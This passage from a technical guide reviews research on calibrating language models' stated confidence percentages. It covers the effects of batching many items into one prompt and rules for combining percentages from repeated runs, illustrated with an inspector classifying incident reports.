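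### Training a model to give better percentages

A developer can also train the model to state better percentages instead of correcting them afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to produce those that earn a higher reward. Its method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01.

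The score needs the point for being right, because with the squared error alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and writing 0%. With both parts, an answer that has a chance p of being right, and is stated with that percentage, scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The log score wouldn't work in place of the squared error, because its penalties are so large that a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would score higher on average than an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated as 50%.

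Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with the same model trained only to be right:

| Measure | Trained to be right | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same kind of question | 37 points | 3 points |
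| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six other sets | 46 points | 21 points |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always writes 100% has an ECE of 37 points. RLCR also raised AUROC on the training task from 0.50 to 0.69, so the new percentages ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often. Much of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number lowered its ECE only from 37 to 34 points. But an error of 21 points on other tasks is still large, and a user would need labelled items to correct it.

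*ConfTuner* trains only the percentage and needs much less computation. After the model answers, the software reads the probability the model gives to each number from 0 to 100. The penalty is the average squared error of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 90 a probability of 0.6 and 50 a probability of 0.4, and its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586. Training shifts probability towards numbers with smaller errors. It used 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

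Across five sets of questions, ConfTuner reduced the average ECE of a Llama model from 28 points to 11 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. The gains were smaller on the set with yes-or-no answers, where ECE fell from 14.7 points to 13.9.

Both methods require a model whose weights the user can change and questions with known answers, so the inspector can't apply them directly to Claude or GPT. ConfTuner gets around this by training a small open model to rate a commercial model's answers. A trained Llama model rated GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 10 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o's own percentages. On the yes-or-no questions, the ECE hardly changed, but AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.65, which would help an inspector choose reports to check.

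If you can read an open model's internal state, you can train a probe on it instead of changing the model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained probes with the Brier score on thousands of labelled comparisons between answers. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probe's ECE on judging correctness was 2.5 points, compared with 13.1 for stated confidence. On an easier dataset that it hadn't been trained on, the probe was underconfident and had a higher ECE than stated confidence, 6.7 points compared with 4.5.

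### Comparing an answer with invented alternatives

DINCO, the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, needs no labels or training. The model invents alternatives to its answer and states its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. If it gives 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, DINCO divides each figure by the 120% total to get 50%. It then averages the result with the agreement rate over several runs.

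The method assumes that a model tends to accept whatever claim it reads when it knows little about the subject, so high confidence in several incompatible answers is a sign that its confidence is unreliable. The method uses ten calls per item, split between repeated runs and alternative answers, plus a small model that detects when two alternatives mean the same thing.

On difficult factual questions, the version that needs only written text had these results:

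| Model | Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Agreement rate over ten runs | 22 points | 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1 | DINCO | 16 points | 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agreement rate over ten runs | 17 points | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DINCO | 8 points | 0.697 |

DINCO was better calibrated but ranked answers less well, so it would be a poor choice for deciding which reports to check. With access to token probabilities, it did much better on GPT-4.1, with an ECE of 9 points and an AUROC of 0.786.

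A YES-or-NO question has only one alternative, so the inspector could use the same idea with two calls. If the model gives 95% to "this report describes an incident" and 60% to "this report does not describe an incident", dividing 95% by the total of 155% gives a P(YES) of 61%. The DINCO tests didn't include this kind of question, and the inspector would have to compare the result with ordinary recalibration on labelled reports before paying for the second call.

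## What happens when many items share one prompt

A correction fitted to one prompt may not suit another, and one of the most common changes is to add more items to the prompt. The inspector could send 20 reports together and ask for a numbered list of answers, each with its own percentage. A group of items sent in one prompt is a *batch*. Batching can cut the cost of a job by more than 80%, but each answer can then depend on the other items in the prompt.

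### What batching saves

Batching lowers the input cost because you send the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each item takes 100. An item sent alone uses 1,100 input tokens. In a batch of 20, each item's share of the instructions is 50 tokens, so it uses 150 in total. For 1,000 items at $8 per million input tokens, the input cost falls from $8.80 to $1.20.

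Larger batches save little more. In batches of 100, each item uses 110 tokens, which saves only another 32 cents on the whole job. Discounts for repeated text can also shrink the benefit of batching. If a service takes 90% off instructions it has recently processed, an item sent alone costs as much as 200 full-price tokens, not much more than the 150 in a batch of 20.

Batching saves much less when the items are long. The inspector's reports take 2,000 tokens each, and the prompt suggested earlier takes about 200, so batches of 20 would cut the input cost by only 9%. The model still has to write an answer for every report.

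### What batching changes

In a batch of 20 reports, the seventh answer can depend on all 20 reports and the first six answers, because all of them come before it in the text. After six NOs, the model may be more likely to write NO again. A report of a loose handrail may seem trivial next to one about an explosion, and get a NO that it wouldn't have got on its own. The model's standard for YES may also drift over a long list.

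The percentages may even change their meaning, if the model uses them to show which answers in the batch are more certain than others. Suppose it writes 95% for the surer of two answers and 70% for the other, whatever the batch contains:

| Batch | True chance that the answer is right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% |
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 95% |
| B | 60% | 70% |

The order is correct within each batch, but when the inspector sorts all four answers together, one with a 90% chance of being right ranks below one with a 75% chance. Recalibration can't fix this, because a stated 95% corresponds to a 99% chance of being right in one batch and a 75% chance in the other.

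Batches also make clerical errors possible. If the model skips the fourth report, every later answer may end up next to the wrong report. The inspector can guard against this by giving each report a code, asking the model to repeat the code with its answer, and using software to check that every code appears exactly once.

### How large a batch can be

In the largest test of batch size, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. The experiments, reported in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text*, also varied the number of questions about each tweet and produced 963,151 classifications. For six of the eight models, accuracy in batches of 100 was within two percentage points of accuracy on single tweets.

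In batches of more than 100 items, the results depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000, while the Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, and the software could not read many of their replies. GPT-5 nano had started to decline in batches of five.

The task most like the inspector's was deciding whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation. Most models lost five to nine points on it when 1,000 tweets shared a prompt, a larger drop than the overall figures suggest. However, several models were better at sorting tweets into six topics when the batches were large, perhaps because the other tweets showed the range of topics.

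In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models prompts containing 2 to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had answered correctly when given alone. Success rates fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and clearly above 200. With 1,000 items or more, no model got the total right more than 40% of the time.

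Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Pipal and colleagues marked every label separately, while Chen and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the total was exactly right. Suppose each verdict has a 99.5% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The expected accuracy per label is then 99.5% however many items there are, but the chance that all the verdicts are right is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, for 100 items, and less than 1% for 1,000. Getting the total exactly right is not quite the same as getting every verdict right, because opposite errors can cancel in a total, and the model can also miscount correct verdicts.

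Scoring doesn't explain everything, though. When Chen and colleagues also asked for the individual verdicts, some models made many errors in the same run. Grok 4 Fast got at least one verdict wrong in 22% of runs, and those runs averaged 117 wrong verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors in 13% of runs, but those runs averaged only 5.5 wrong verdicts. The models seldom warned that a batch had gone wrong. In the 171 runs where a model left out some of the items, it suggested smaller batches in only 27.

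In both studies, the number of judgements mattered more than the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues more than doubled the length of each item with irrelevant sentences, and success rates hardly changed. That padding was easy to ignore because it was repetitive and labelled as irrelevant, but they also compared the longest and shortest real items. Length still made almost no difference when the number of items stayed the same. In the tweet study, asking 25 questions about each tweet lowered accuracy, but adding the same amount of background text to a four-question prompt did not.

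For short, fairly clear items, batches of 20 to 50 therefore seem safe with most models. Neither study shows that they are safe for borderline items. Chen and colleagues excluded items that were hard for even one model, and the accuracy in the tweet study would stay the same if batching corrected as many verdicts as it made wrong.

### How earlier verdicts affect later ones

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examined changes in the verdicts themselves. Twelve models answered YES-or-NO questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 other questions with their answers. Those answers were 90% NO, 90% YES or evenly split. Temkit ran every version ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

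The model's most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of comparisons when the item followed a history of earlier answers. The share was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains only a small part of this, because repeated runs on an item by itself nearly always agreed. However, a third of the test items were meant to be borderline, so verdicts should change less often in a set of clear cases.

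The direction of the change is harder to establish. Temkit concludes that verdicts move towards the earlier ones, and that a history of NOs pulls harder than a history of YESes. The paper's own formula gives a different picture:

| Earlier answers | Change in the share of YES verdicts |
|---|---|
| 90% NO | +11 points |
| Half YES, half NO | +10 points |
| 90% YES | +5 points |

All three histories made YES more common than when an item stood alone. But YES was less common after a history of YESes than after the balanced history, which is the opposite of copying. Other results in the paper support this reading. The token probability of YES rose in GPT-4.1 Nano after both kinds of one-sided history, and some comments that the model had always rejected alone were always accepted after a run of NOs. Temkit excluded the 7% of replies that contained no clear verdict, and these were more common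 when an item stood alone, which may explain part of the shift.

Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. In a test on two small models, the effect was the same whether five mostly negative answers came at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50. This is weak evidence about position, because the other 45 answers were balanced and a balanced history had almost the full effect by itself. It therefore gives little support to Temkit's inference that a few one-sided answers are enough wherever they appear. Earlier judgements seem to matter more than other earlier text. For GPT-4.1 Nano, 50 balanced judgements moved the verdicts on code by 30 points, while 50 general-knowledge questions moved them by 5.

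Temkit's models received a conversation with one item per turn, and the experimenter supplied the earlier answers. A list of reports in a single prompt may work differently. The results are still a good reason to be careful with the inspector's pile, where incidents are rare and almost any batch will be mostly NOs.

Temkit recommends a fresh prompt for every important item or, if that takes too many tokens, for the items on which the model is unsure. With the token counts used earlier, running everything in batches of 20 and then asking again individually about the least certain fifth would use 150 + 0.2 × 1,100 = 370 tokens per item, about a third of the 1,100 needed to send each item alone.

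### Picking the least certain items from a list

If the inspector only wants to know which answers to check, the model could compare the answers and pick the doubtful ones without writing any percentages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested this on tweets about disasters. Four models first labelled each tweet, for example as useful for humanitarian aid or not. The researchers then used two methods to choose a fifth of the tweets for a person to check. In the first method, the model gave a probability for each label in a separate prompt, and the person got the tweets whose labels had the lowest probabilities. In the second, the model picked the most doubtful fifth from a list of 25, 50 or 100 labelled tweets.

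They calculated how accurate the labels would be if the person corrected every error among the chosen tweets. These are the averages over six disasters for the two-label task, with the expected result of checking a random fifth for comparison:

| Model | No checking | Random fifth | Separate probabilities | Lists of 100 | Lists of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 79% | 87% | 89% | 89% |
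| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 86% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 78% | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 80% |

dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that separate probabilities are more reliable. They beat random checking in every case but one, across this task and another with five labels, while list choices failed to beat it more often. The choices also changed when the researchers shuffled the list. On a scale where 1 means identical choices and 0 means chance agreement, GPT-4o's choices from lists of 100 scored between 0.26 and 0.69 on the two-label task. Some replies were unusable because the model picked the wrong number of tweets, repeated some, altered their codes or even corrected their grammar.

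GPT-4o did better with lists in the table than the conclusion suggests. Its list choices matched or beat its separate probabilities for all six disasters, though they did slightly worse on the task with five labels. But the list method had an advantage, because each choice was a majority vote over up to ten shuffled lists, while the separate probabilities came from one prompt per tweet. Running each list only once would probably give worse results.

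Picking a fixed number of items from each short list can also miss errors that are unevenly spread across the lists. If the model must pick five tweets from each of two lists of 25, and one list contains nine errors while the other contains one, it can find at most six of the ten errors. Picking the top ten from a single ranking of all 50 could find all ten. Percentages that only rank answers within a batch would cause the same problem.

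All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle lists much better. No comparable test of more recent models seems to exist.

### When seeing several items helps

Comparison can also improve judgements. An inspector who reads ten reports of minor faults together may find it easier to apply the same standard to each, and the same could be true of a model.

In *Batch-of-Thought*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a form of this idea. A model answered each question separately, and a second prompt then presented four or eight of the answers together for review. The review gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 1 and sent doubtful ones back for another attempt. In one batch, two questions described the same scene, in which some children had not been vaccinated, which annoyed Mary but not Betty. One question asked who knew that vaccines don't cause autism, and the other asked who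 believed that they do. The model had answered "Mary" to both. Each answer looked plausible alone, but reviewing them together exposed the contradiction, and the model changed the second answer to "Betty".

The researchers compared this with a review of each answer alone, using GPT-4o. They used the KS statistic to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the largest difference, across all possible confidence cut-offs, between the share of right answers below the cut-off and the share of wrong answers below it. It is 0 if confidence is unrelated to being right and 1 if the separation is perfect.

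| Questions | Review | Accuracy | ECE | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text message spam? | Alone | 85.4% | 10.4 points | 0.36 |
| | Together | 88.7% | 6.3 points | 0.63 |
| Whom does a sentence refer to? | Alone | 87.9% | 3.5 points | 0.38 |
| | Together | 89.0% | 1.3 points | 0.44 |
| Graduate-level science | Alone | 45.9% | 32.9 points | 0.27 |
| | Together | 48.8% | 31.7 points | 0.37 |

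Higher accuracy could account for much of the improvement in calibration. If an overconfident model gets 3.3 points more accurate and its percentages stay the same, its ECE falls by about 3.3 points. On spam, ECE fell by 4.1 points. The rise in KS is stronger evidence that the joint review produced more informative percentages. KS rose most on spam, the task closest to the inspector's.

The best batch size varied with the task. Accuracy on spam was highest in batches of 16, the largest tested, while accuracy on the science questions peaked in batches of two to four and the gain had vanished by 16. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this decline to shorter reasoning, since the model's individual responses were 30% shorter on average in batches of eight than in batches of four. Joint review also slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics, from 86.5% to 85.3%, perhaps because a mistake shared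 by several answers looks like agreement.

Newer models can benefit from related items too. In *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, used people's backgrounds and some of their survey answers to predict their other answers. Grouping related questions raised accuracy in 46 of 48 settings, and random groups did worse than related ones. Part of the gain comes from the sample answers, because questions in a batch also shared the ones chosen for one another. The researchers didn't ask the models for their confidence.

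The inspector can group reports by subject, such as forklifts or ladders, and shuffle them within each group. This keeps similar items together while still following Temkit's advice to mix items likely to get a YES with items likely to get a NO. Sorting the reports by how serious they look would be a mistake, because some batches would then contain almost nothing but incidents.

### Testing a batch size

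No published study seems to have measured how the calibration of stated percentages changes as a batch grows. Yang and colleagues come closest. They compared reviewing items together with reviewing them separately, but they did not report calibration across a range of batch sizes, and they obtained the model's confidence through a second prompt. A user who wants percentages from batches therefore has to test their calibration.

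The inspector could run 200 labelled reports one at a time, then again in shuffled batches of 5, 20 and 50. The other reports in each batch should come from the ordinary pile, so that incidents are as rare as in real use. Running each version twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

Chance can also distort the comparison of accuracy. Suppose batching turns ten right verdicts wrong and four wrong verdicts right. This is only weak evidence that batching lowers accuracy, because 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly 18% of the time.

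To check the percentages, the inspector should compare the Brier score, ECE and AUROC at each batch size, calculated across all the labelled reports. If AUROC is high within batches but much lower when the batches are combined, the model is probably ranking answers within each batch. A more direct test is to run the same 20 reports twice, once in batches with very clear reports and once in batches with very doubtful ones. If a report's verdict stays the same, the chance that it is right shouldn't depend on the other reports in the batch. If the percentages rise among doubtful reports and fall among clear ones, they are at least partly ranks.

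Errors in the same batch may also occur together, which makes a labelled sample less informative than its size suggests. Yang and colleagues use a standard formula from survey sampling for this. If errors in the same batch have a correlation of ρ, then n labelled answers from batches of N are worth

n / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 labelled reports in ten full batches of 20 are worth only about 69. Spreading the labelled reports over many batches, with one or two in each, avoids most of this loss.

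Whatever batch size the inspector chooses, the reports used for recalibration should go through the model in the same way as the rest.

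## How to combine percentages from repeated batches

If the inspector runs the same reports through the model several times, each report gets several answers and percentages, which may conflict. The inspector then needs a rule for combining them into one probability. The common rules can give very different results, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how much new information each run adds.

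### Six rules applied to the same replies

Suppose three runs on one report give "YES, 90%", "YES, 60%" and "NO, 70%", so the P(YES) values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. On a second report, the runs give "NO, 55%", "NO, 55%" and "YES, 95%", so the values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95.

| Rule | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | YES | NO |
| Confidence-weighted vote (share for YES) | 68% | 46% |
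| Median P(YES) | 60% | 45% |
| Mean P(YES) | 60% | 62% |
| Mean log-odds | 64% | 70% |
| Multiplied odds | 85% | 93% |

All the rules favour YES on the first report. On the second, the first three favour NO and the others favour YES.

A *majority vote* counts a YES at 51% the same as a YES at 99%. That makes sense only if the percentages don't help show which runs are right.

A *confidence-weighted vote* adds up the percentages for each answer. On the first report, YES has 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and NO has 0.7, so YES gets 1.5 / 2.2, or 68% of the weight. This share is not a probability, since a single reply of "YES, 60%" would give YES 100% of the weight. The rule also counts an answer at 50% as half a vote, although 50% favors neither answer.

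The *mean* avoids both problems. On the second report, each NO lowers the total by 5 points from an even split, and the YES raises it by 45. The mean therefore works like a vote in which each run is weighted by its distance from 50%. Using the mean assumes that the runs are noisy readings of one number. Using the *median* assumes the same, but the median is the middle reading, so a single extreme run can't move it far.

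The *mean log-odds* rule averages ln(p / (1 − p)) and converts the result back to a probability. For the first report, the average is (2.20 + 0.41 − 0.85) / 3 = 0.59, which converts to 64%. This rule also treats the runs as readings of one number, but it gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale. The step from 95% to 99% is about as large in log-odds as the step from 80% to 95%.

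*Multiplying the odds* for the first report gives 9 × 1.5 × 0.43, or 5.8 to 1, which is 85%. This is correct if every run is a separate piece of evidence and YES and NO were equally likely to begin with.

Both rules that use odds fail when a run states 100%. If the runs give "YES, 100%", "NO, 80%" and "NO, 80%", the first run's odds are infinite, so the combined probability of YES is 100% whatever the other two runs say. If another run gives "NO, 100%", the result is undefined. Capping the stated percentages solves this, but the result then depends on the cap, as it does in recalibration. In this example, the mean log-odds rule gives 65% with a cap of 99% and 80% with a cap of 99.9%. The ordinary mean is 47% and needs no cap.

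### Repeated runs share most of their errors

If a model mistakes a drill for a real evacuation in one run, it will probably make the same mistake in the others. Multiplying the odds from three runs would therefore count much of the same evidence three times. Multiplying suits separate evidence, such as accounts from three witnesses who each saw a different part of an accident.

The rule's error is even larger when incidents are rare. Suppose 2% of reports describe an incident, which is odds of 1 to 49, and each percentage already takes this into account. Multiplying the odds from the three runs counts the 1 to 49 three times, so the inspector has to multiply by 49 twice to cancel the extra two. The first report's odds become about 13,900 to 1, which would make an incident almost certain even though one of the three replies was NO.

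If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of r, the average of n runs is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the formula that applied earlier to labelled reports from the same batch. With r = 0.5, ten runs are worth 10 / 5.5, or 1.8. Even a thousand runs would be worth slightly less than two.

Repetition reduces the random variation between runs, but it can't remove an error they share. Suppose the accurate figure for a report is 50%, but the model's percentages vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the runs vary independently, the average of nine has a standard deviation of only 5 points, but it is still about 20 points too high. Majority votes can even become less accurate with more runs. If a report describes an incident and the model answers NO in 70% of runs, the majority of five runs is wrong 84% of the time, and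 the majority of 25 is wrong 98% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly such errors are correlated. They repeatedly asked each model to choose the better of two answers and took a majority vote. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the correlation between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five votes were therefore worth just over one independent vote for Qwen3 and about 1.3 for MiniMax.

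They also predicted the accuracy of the majority votes. The median error was 7.8 percentage points when they assumed the votes were independent and 0.8 points when they took the correlation into account. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.69 their formula gives 81%.

Their most prominent example is less convincing. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, so the small increase doesn't show that correlation prevented a larger gain.

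Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, though, because Kohli included many pairs on which people disagreed and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

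*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for 83 mistakes that a specialised judging model made with high confidence. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. However, the label itself may be wrong when several models all disagree with it. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking risky panel verdicts against source documents instead of trusting the agreement.

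### Why ten YES answers don't make YES certain

Suppose ten runs all give "YES, 60%". The agreement rate is 100% and the mean P(YES) is 60%. These figures are consistent, because a model that assigns YES a 60% probability should answer YES every time. If the 60% is accurate, 40 out of 100 such reports describe no incident. Multiplying the odds from the ten replies would instead give a 98% chance of an incident.

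The agreement rate estimates how often the model would give a particular answer, not how often that answer is right. For example, a judge model that always prefers the first answer it sees will be perfectly consistent if the order stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) studied 21 judge models and found two that had a repeat consistency above 0.95 but were strongly biased by the order of the answers they compared.

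This distinction matters for a result that could easily be mistaken for a general rule about how many runs to use. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare pairs of replies to 29 questions, 50 times each. A single run matched the majority verdict of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, matching that verdict 90% of the time took about three runs, and matching it 95% of the time took 11.

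The average of 11 hides two very different groups:

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with few changes of verdict | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with frequent changes | 15 | More than 50 |

Eleven runs are therefore more than necessary for the easy questions and far too few for the hard ones. Yagubyan also describes verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority as incorrect, but the study didn't compare that majority with human judgements, so the result concerns only stability. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons, a kind of error that repeating one prompt would never reveal.

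The mean P(YES) reflects some of the disagreement between runs, since five answers of "YES, 90%" and five of "NO, 90%" average to 50%. Whether it separates right answers from wrong ones better than the agreement rate depends on the model and the task. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that the mean stated confidence over four runs did better in their corrected comparison, while in CoherenceBench the agreement rate did much better than a single stated confidence. Both measures come from the same answers, so you can keep both and compare them on labelled reports without extra runs.

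### Averages are often too close to 50%

Statisticians have found that a simple average of several people's probabilities is often too cautious. Moving the average further from 50%, which they call *extremizing*, tends to make it more accurate.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes this partly to the scale ending at 0% and 100%. Suppose the right figure is 95% and three runs give 99%, 95% and 80%. A run can be at most 5 points too high, but it can be much further too low. Here the low run pulls the mean down to 91%, while the median and the mean log-odds both give 95%.

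The other main reason is that people know different things. Suppose one inspector examines the machine and another interviews the worker, and each independently concludes that there is a 70% chance of an incident. If the chance was 50% beforehand, the two findings together raise it to 84%. If both inspectors had read the same report and nothing else, the combined chance would still be 70%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) show in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average doesn't pool separate information in this way. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model forecasters whose sources partly overlap in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Repeated runs of one model share nearly all their information, so this reason hardly applies to them.

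*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule that uses a single number to set how far to move the average, and applies it to forecasts from over 1,300 experts. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the mean log-odds by a factor. For the first report, a factor of 1 leaves the result at 64%, while a factor of 3 gives 85%, the same as multiplying the odds of the three runs together. If each run is calibrated and the runs' errors follow bell curves with the same correlation r between every pair, the right factor for n runs is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With three runs and r = 0.5, the factor is 1.5 and the result is 71%.

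The inspector should estimate this factor from labelled reports instead of guessing it. Many models write percentages that are too high to begin with, and the right factor for them may be less than 1. Fitting a logistic curve to the labelled reports, as in ordinary recalibration, finds the factor because the curve also multiplies the log-odds by a number.

Keeping only the most confident run would also be a mistake. Jhang cites psychological research showing that averaging two estimates from the same person was more accurate than using one. On two-choice questions, averaging a person's two confidence ratings also improved accuracy more than taking the higher one. This doesn't prove that models work the same way, but the same statistical reason applies, since the highest of several noisy numbers is usually too high.

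### When confident runs deserve more weight

On the second report, two runs answered NO at 55% and one answered YES at 95%. Giving the YES more weight is right only if the model's more confident runs are more accurate than its less confident runs *on the same report*.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested such weights on nine models and four sets of reasoning questions. The paper's method, CISC, gives each run a weight of e^(c/T), where c is the run's confidence and T is a setting tuned on a tenth of the questions. On the second report, with T = 1, the YES has about 1.5 times the weight of each NO, so NO wins. With T = 0.1, the YES has about 55 times the weight of each NO, so YES wins.

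Ten runs weighted by stated confidence from 0 to 100 were as accurate as about 14 runs in a plain vote. Ten runs weighted by P(True), the token probability that the model assigns to its answer being right, were as accurate as about 19 runs in a plain vote. But the gains in accuracy for ten runs were small, averaging 0.4% with stated confidence and 1.1% with P(True) relative to the plain vote.

These weights can fail to help even when the percentages are well calibrated. Suppose a model writes 90% in every run on easy reports and 60% in every run on hard ones, and is right exactly that often. Its percentages are perfectly calibrated and help the inspector decide which reports to check. But all runs on the same report have the same weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one. When Taubenfeld and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the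 right one had the higher stated confidence only 56% of the time.

Voting also helps less on YES-or-NO questions than on questions with many possible answers, such as most of those in their test. If a model solves a mathematics problem in only 40% of runs, the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. On a YES-or-NO question, all the wrong runs give the same answer, so a correct answer that appears in only 40% of runs will usually lose.

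In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) build on CISC by grouping runs with similar reasoning and asking for confidence, in a separate call, for only one run from each group. They report using 47% fewer tokens than CISC with equal or better accuracy. The saving may be smaller, since they also report that the rating calls used 77% of the tokens and that the better of their two grouping methods cut this part by an average of 36%, which implies a total saving of about 28%. An inspector who gets the percentage in the same reply as the answer makes no separate rating calls, so this method would not save any tokens.

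Weighting votes by token probability may not help when a model searches for documents before answering. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested such models and found that the weighted vote was no more accurate than a plain one in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Words copied from a document have high token probabilities whether or not they support the right answer, so runs on the same question got similar weights. They did not test stated percentages, which might behave differently.

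#### Averaging compared with voting

The closest test of averaging stated percentages against voting used mathematics questions. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, asked small open-weight models for an answer and a confidence using five prompts, ranging from one that encouraged caution to one that encouraged confidence. They compared the mean of the five confidences with the agreement rate over five runs of a neutral prompt. Their own method, DirEAG, corrects each prompt's bias, adds up the evidence for each answer and recalibrates the result on labelled questions. On school mathematics problems, the results were:

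| Model | Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | One neutral prompt | 21.5 points | 0.71 |
| | Agreement over five runs | 1.7 points | 0.85 |
| | Mean over five prompts | 10.5 points | 0.85 |
| | DirEAG | 2.8 points | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | One neutral prompt | 45.1 points | 0.54 |
| | Agreement over five runs | 6.5 points | 0.77 |
| | Mean over five prompts | 5.9 points | 0.85 |
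| | DirEAG | 5.9 points | 0.85 |

Both ways of using five replies were much better than a single percentage. The mean ranked Mistral's answers better than the agreement rate did, but it was badly calibrated for Qwen. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because only the mean used five different ones. DirEAG's better calibration on Qwen is unsurprising because it was the only method in the table to use labelled questions. Recalibrating the ordinary mean would probably give an inspector much of the same benefit.

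### Shuffling the batches between rounds

If the errors of identical runs are strongly correlated, changing something between runs may make the average more useful. Batches make this easy, because the inspector can reorder the reports and change which ones share a prompt.

Korikov, Du and colleagues tested this on search results in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025). Three models graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query, and the researchers averaged each passage's grades over up to 15 calls. The table shows GPT-4o's results on legal searches with 90 passages each. The score, out of 100, is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the ranking.

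| How the model saw the passages | One grade each | Mean of 15 grades |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| Batches of 30, same order every time | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| Batches of 30, same passages in a new order | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| Batches of 30, new passages and new order | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| All 90 together, new order | 29.0 | 45.1 |

Batches gave no advantage when the model graded each passage once. After 15 calls, the reshuffled batches of 30 were clearly better than grading passages one at a time. Most of the gain came from changing the order of the passages. Also changing which passages were grouped together added less, but it improved the score in 14 of the 18 comparisons across models, datasets and search lengths. Batches of 90 did badly because the models could hardly tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the list.

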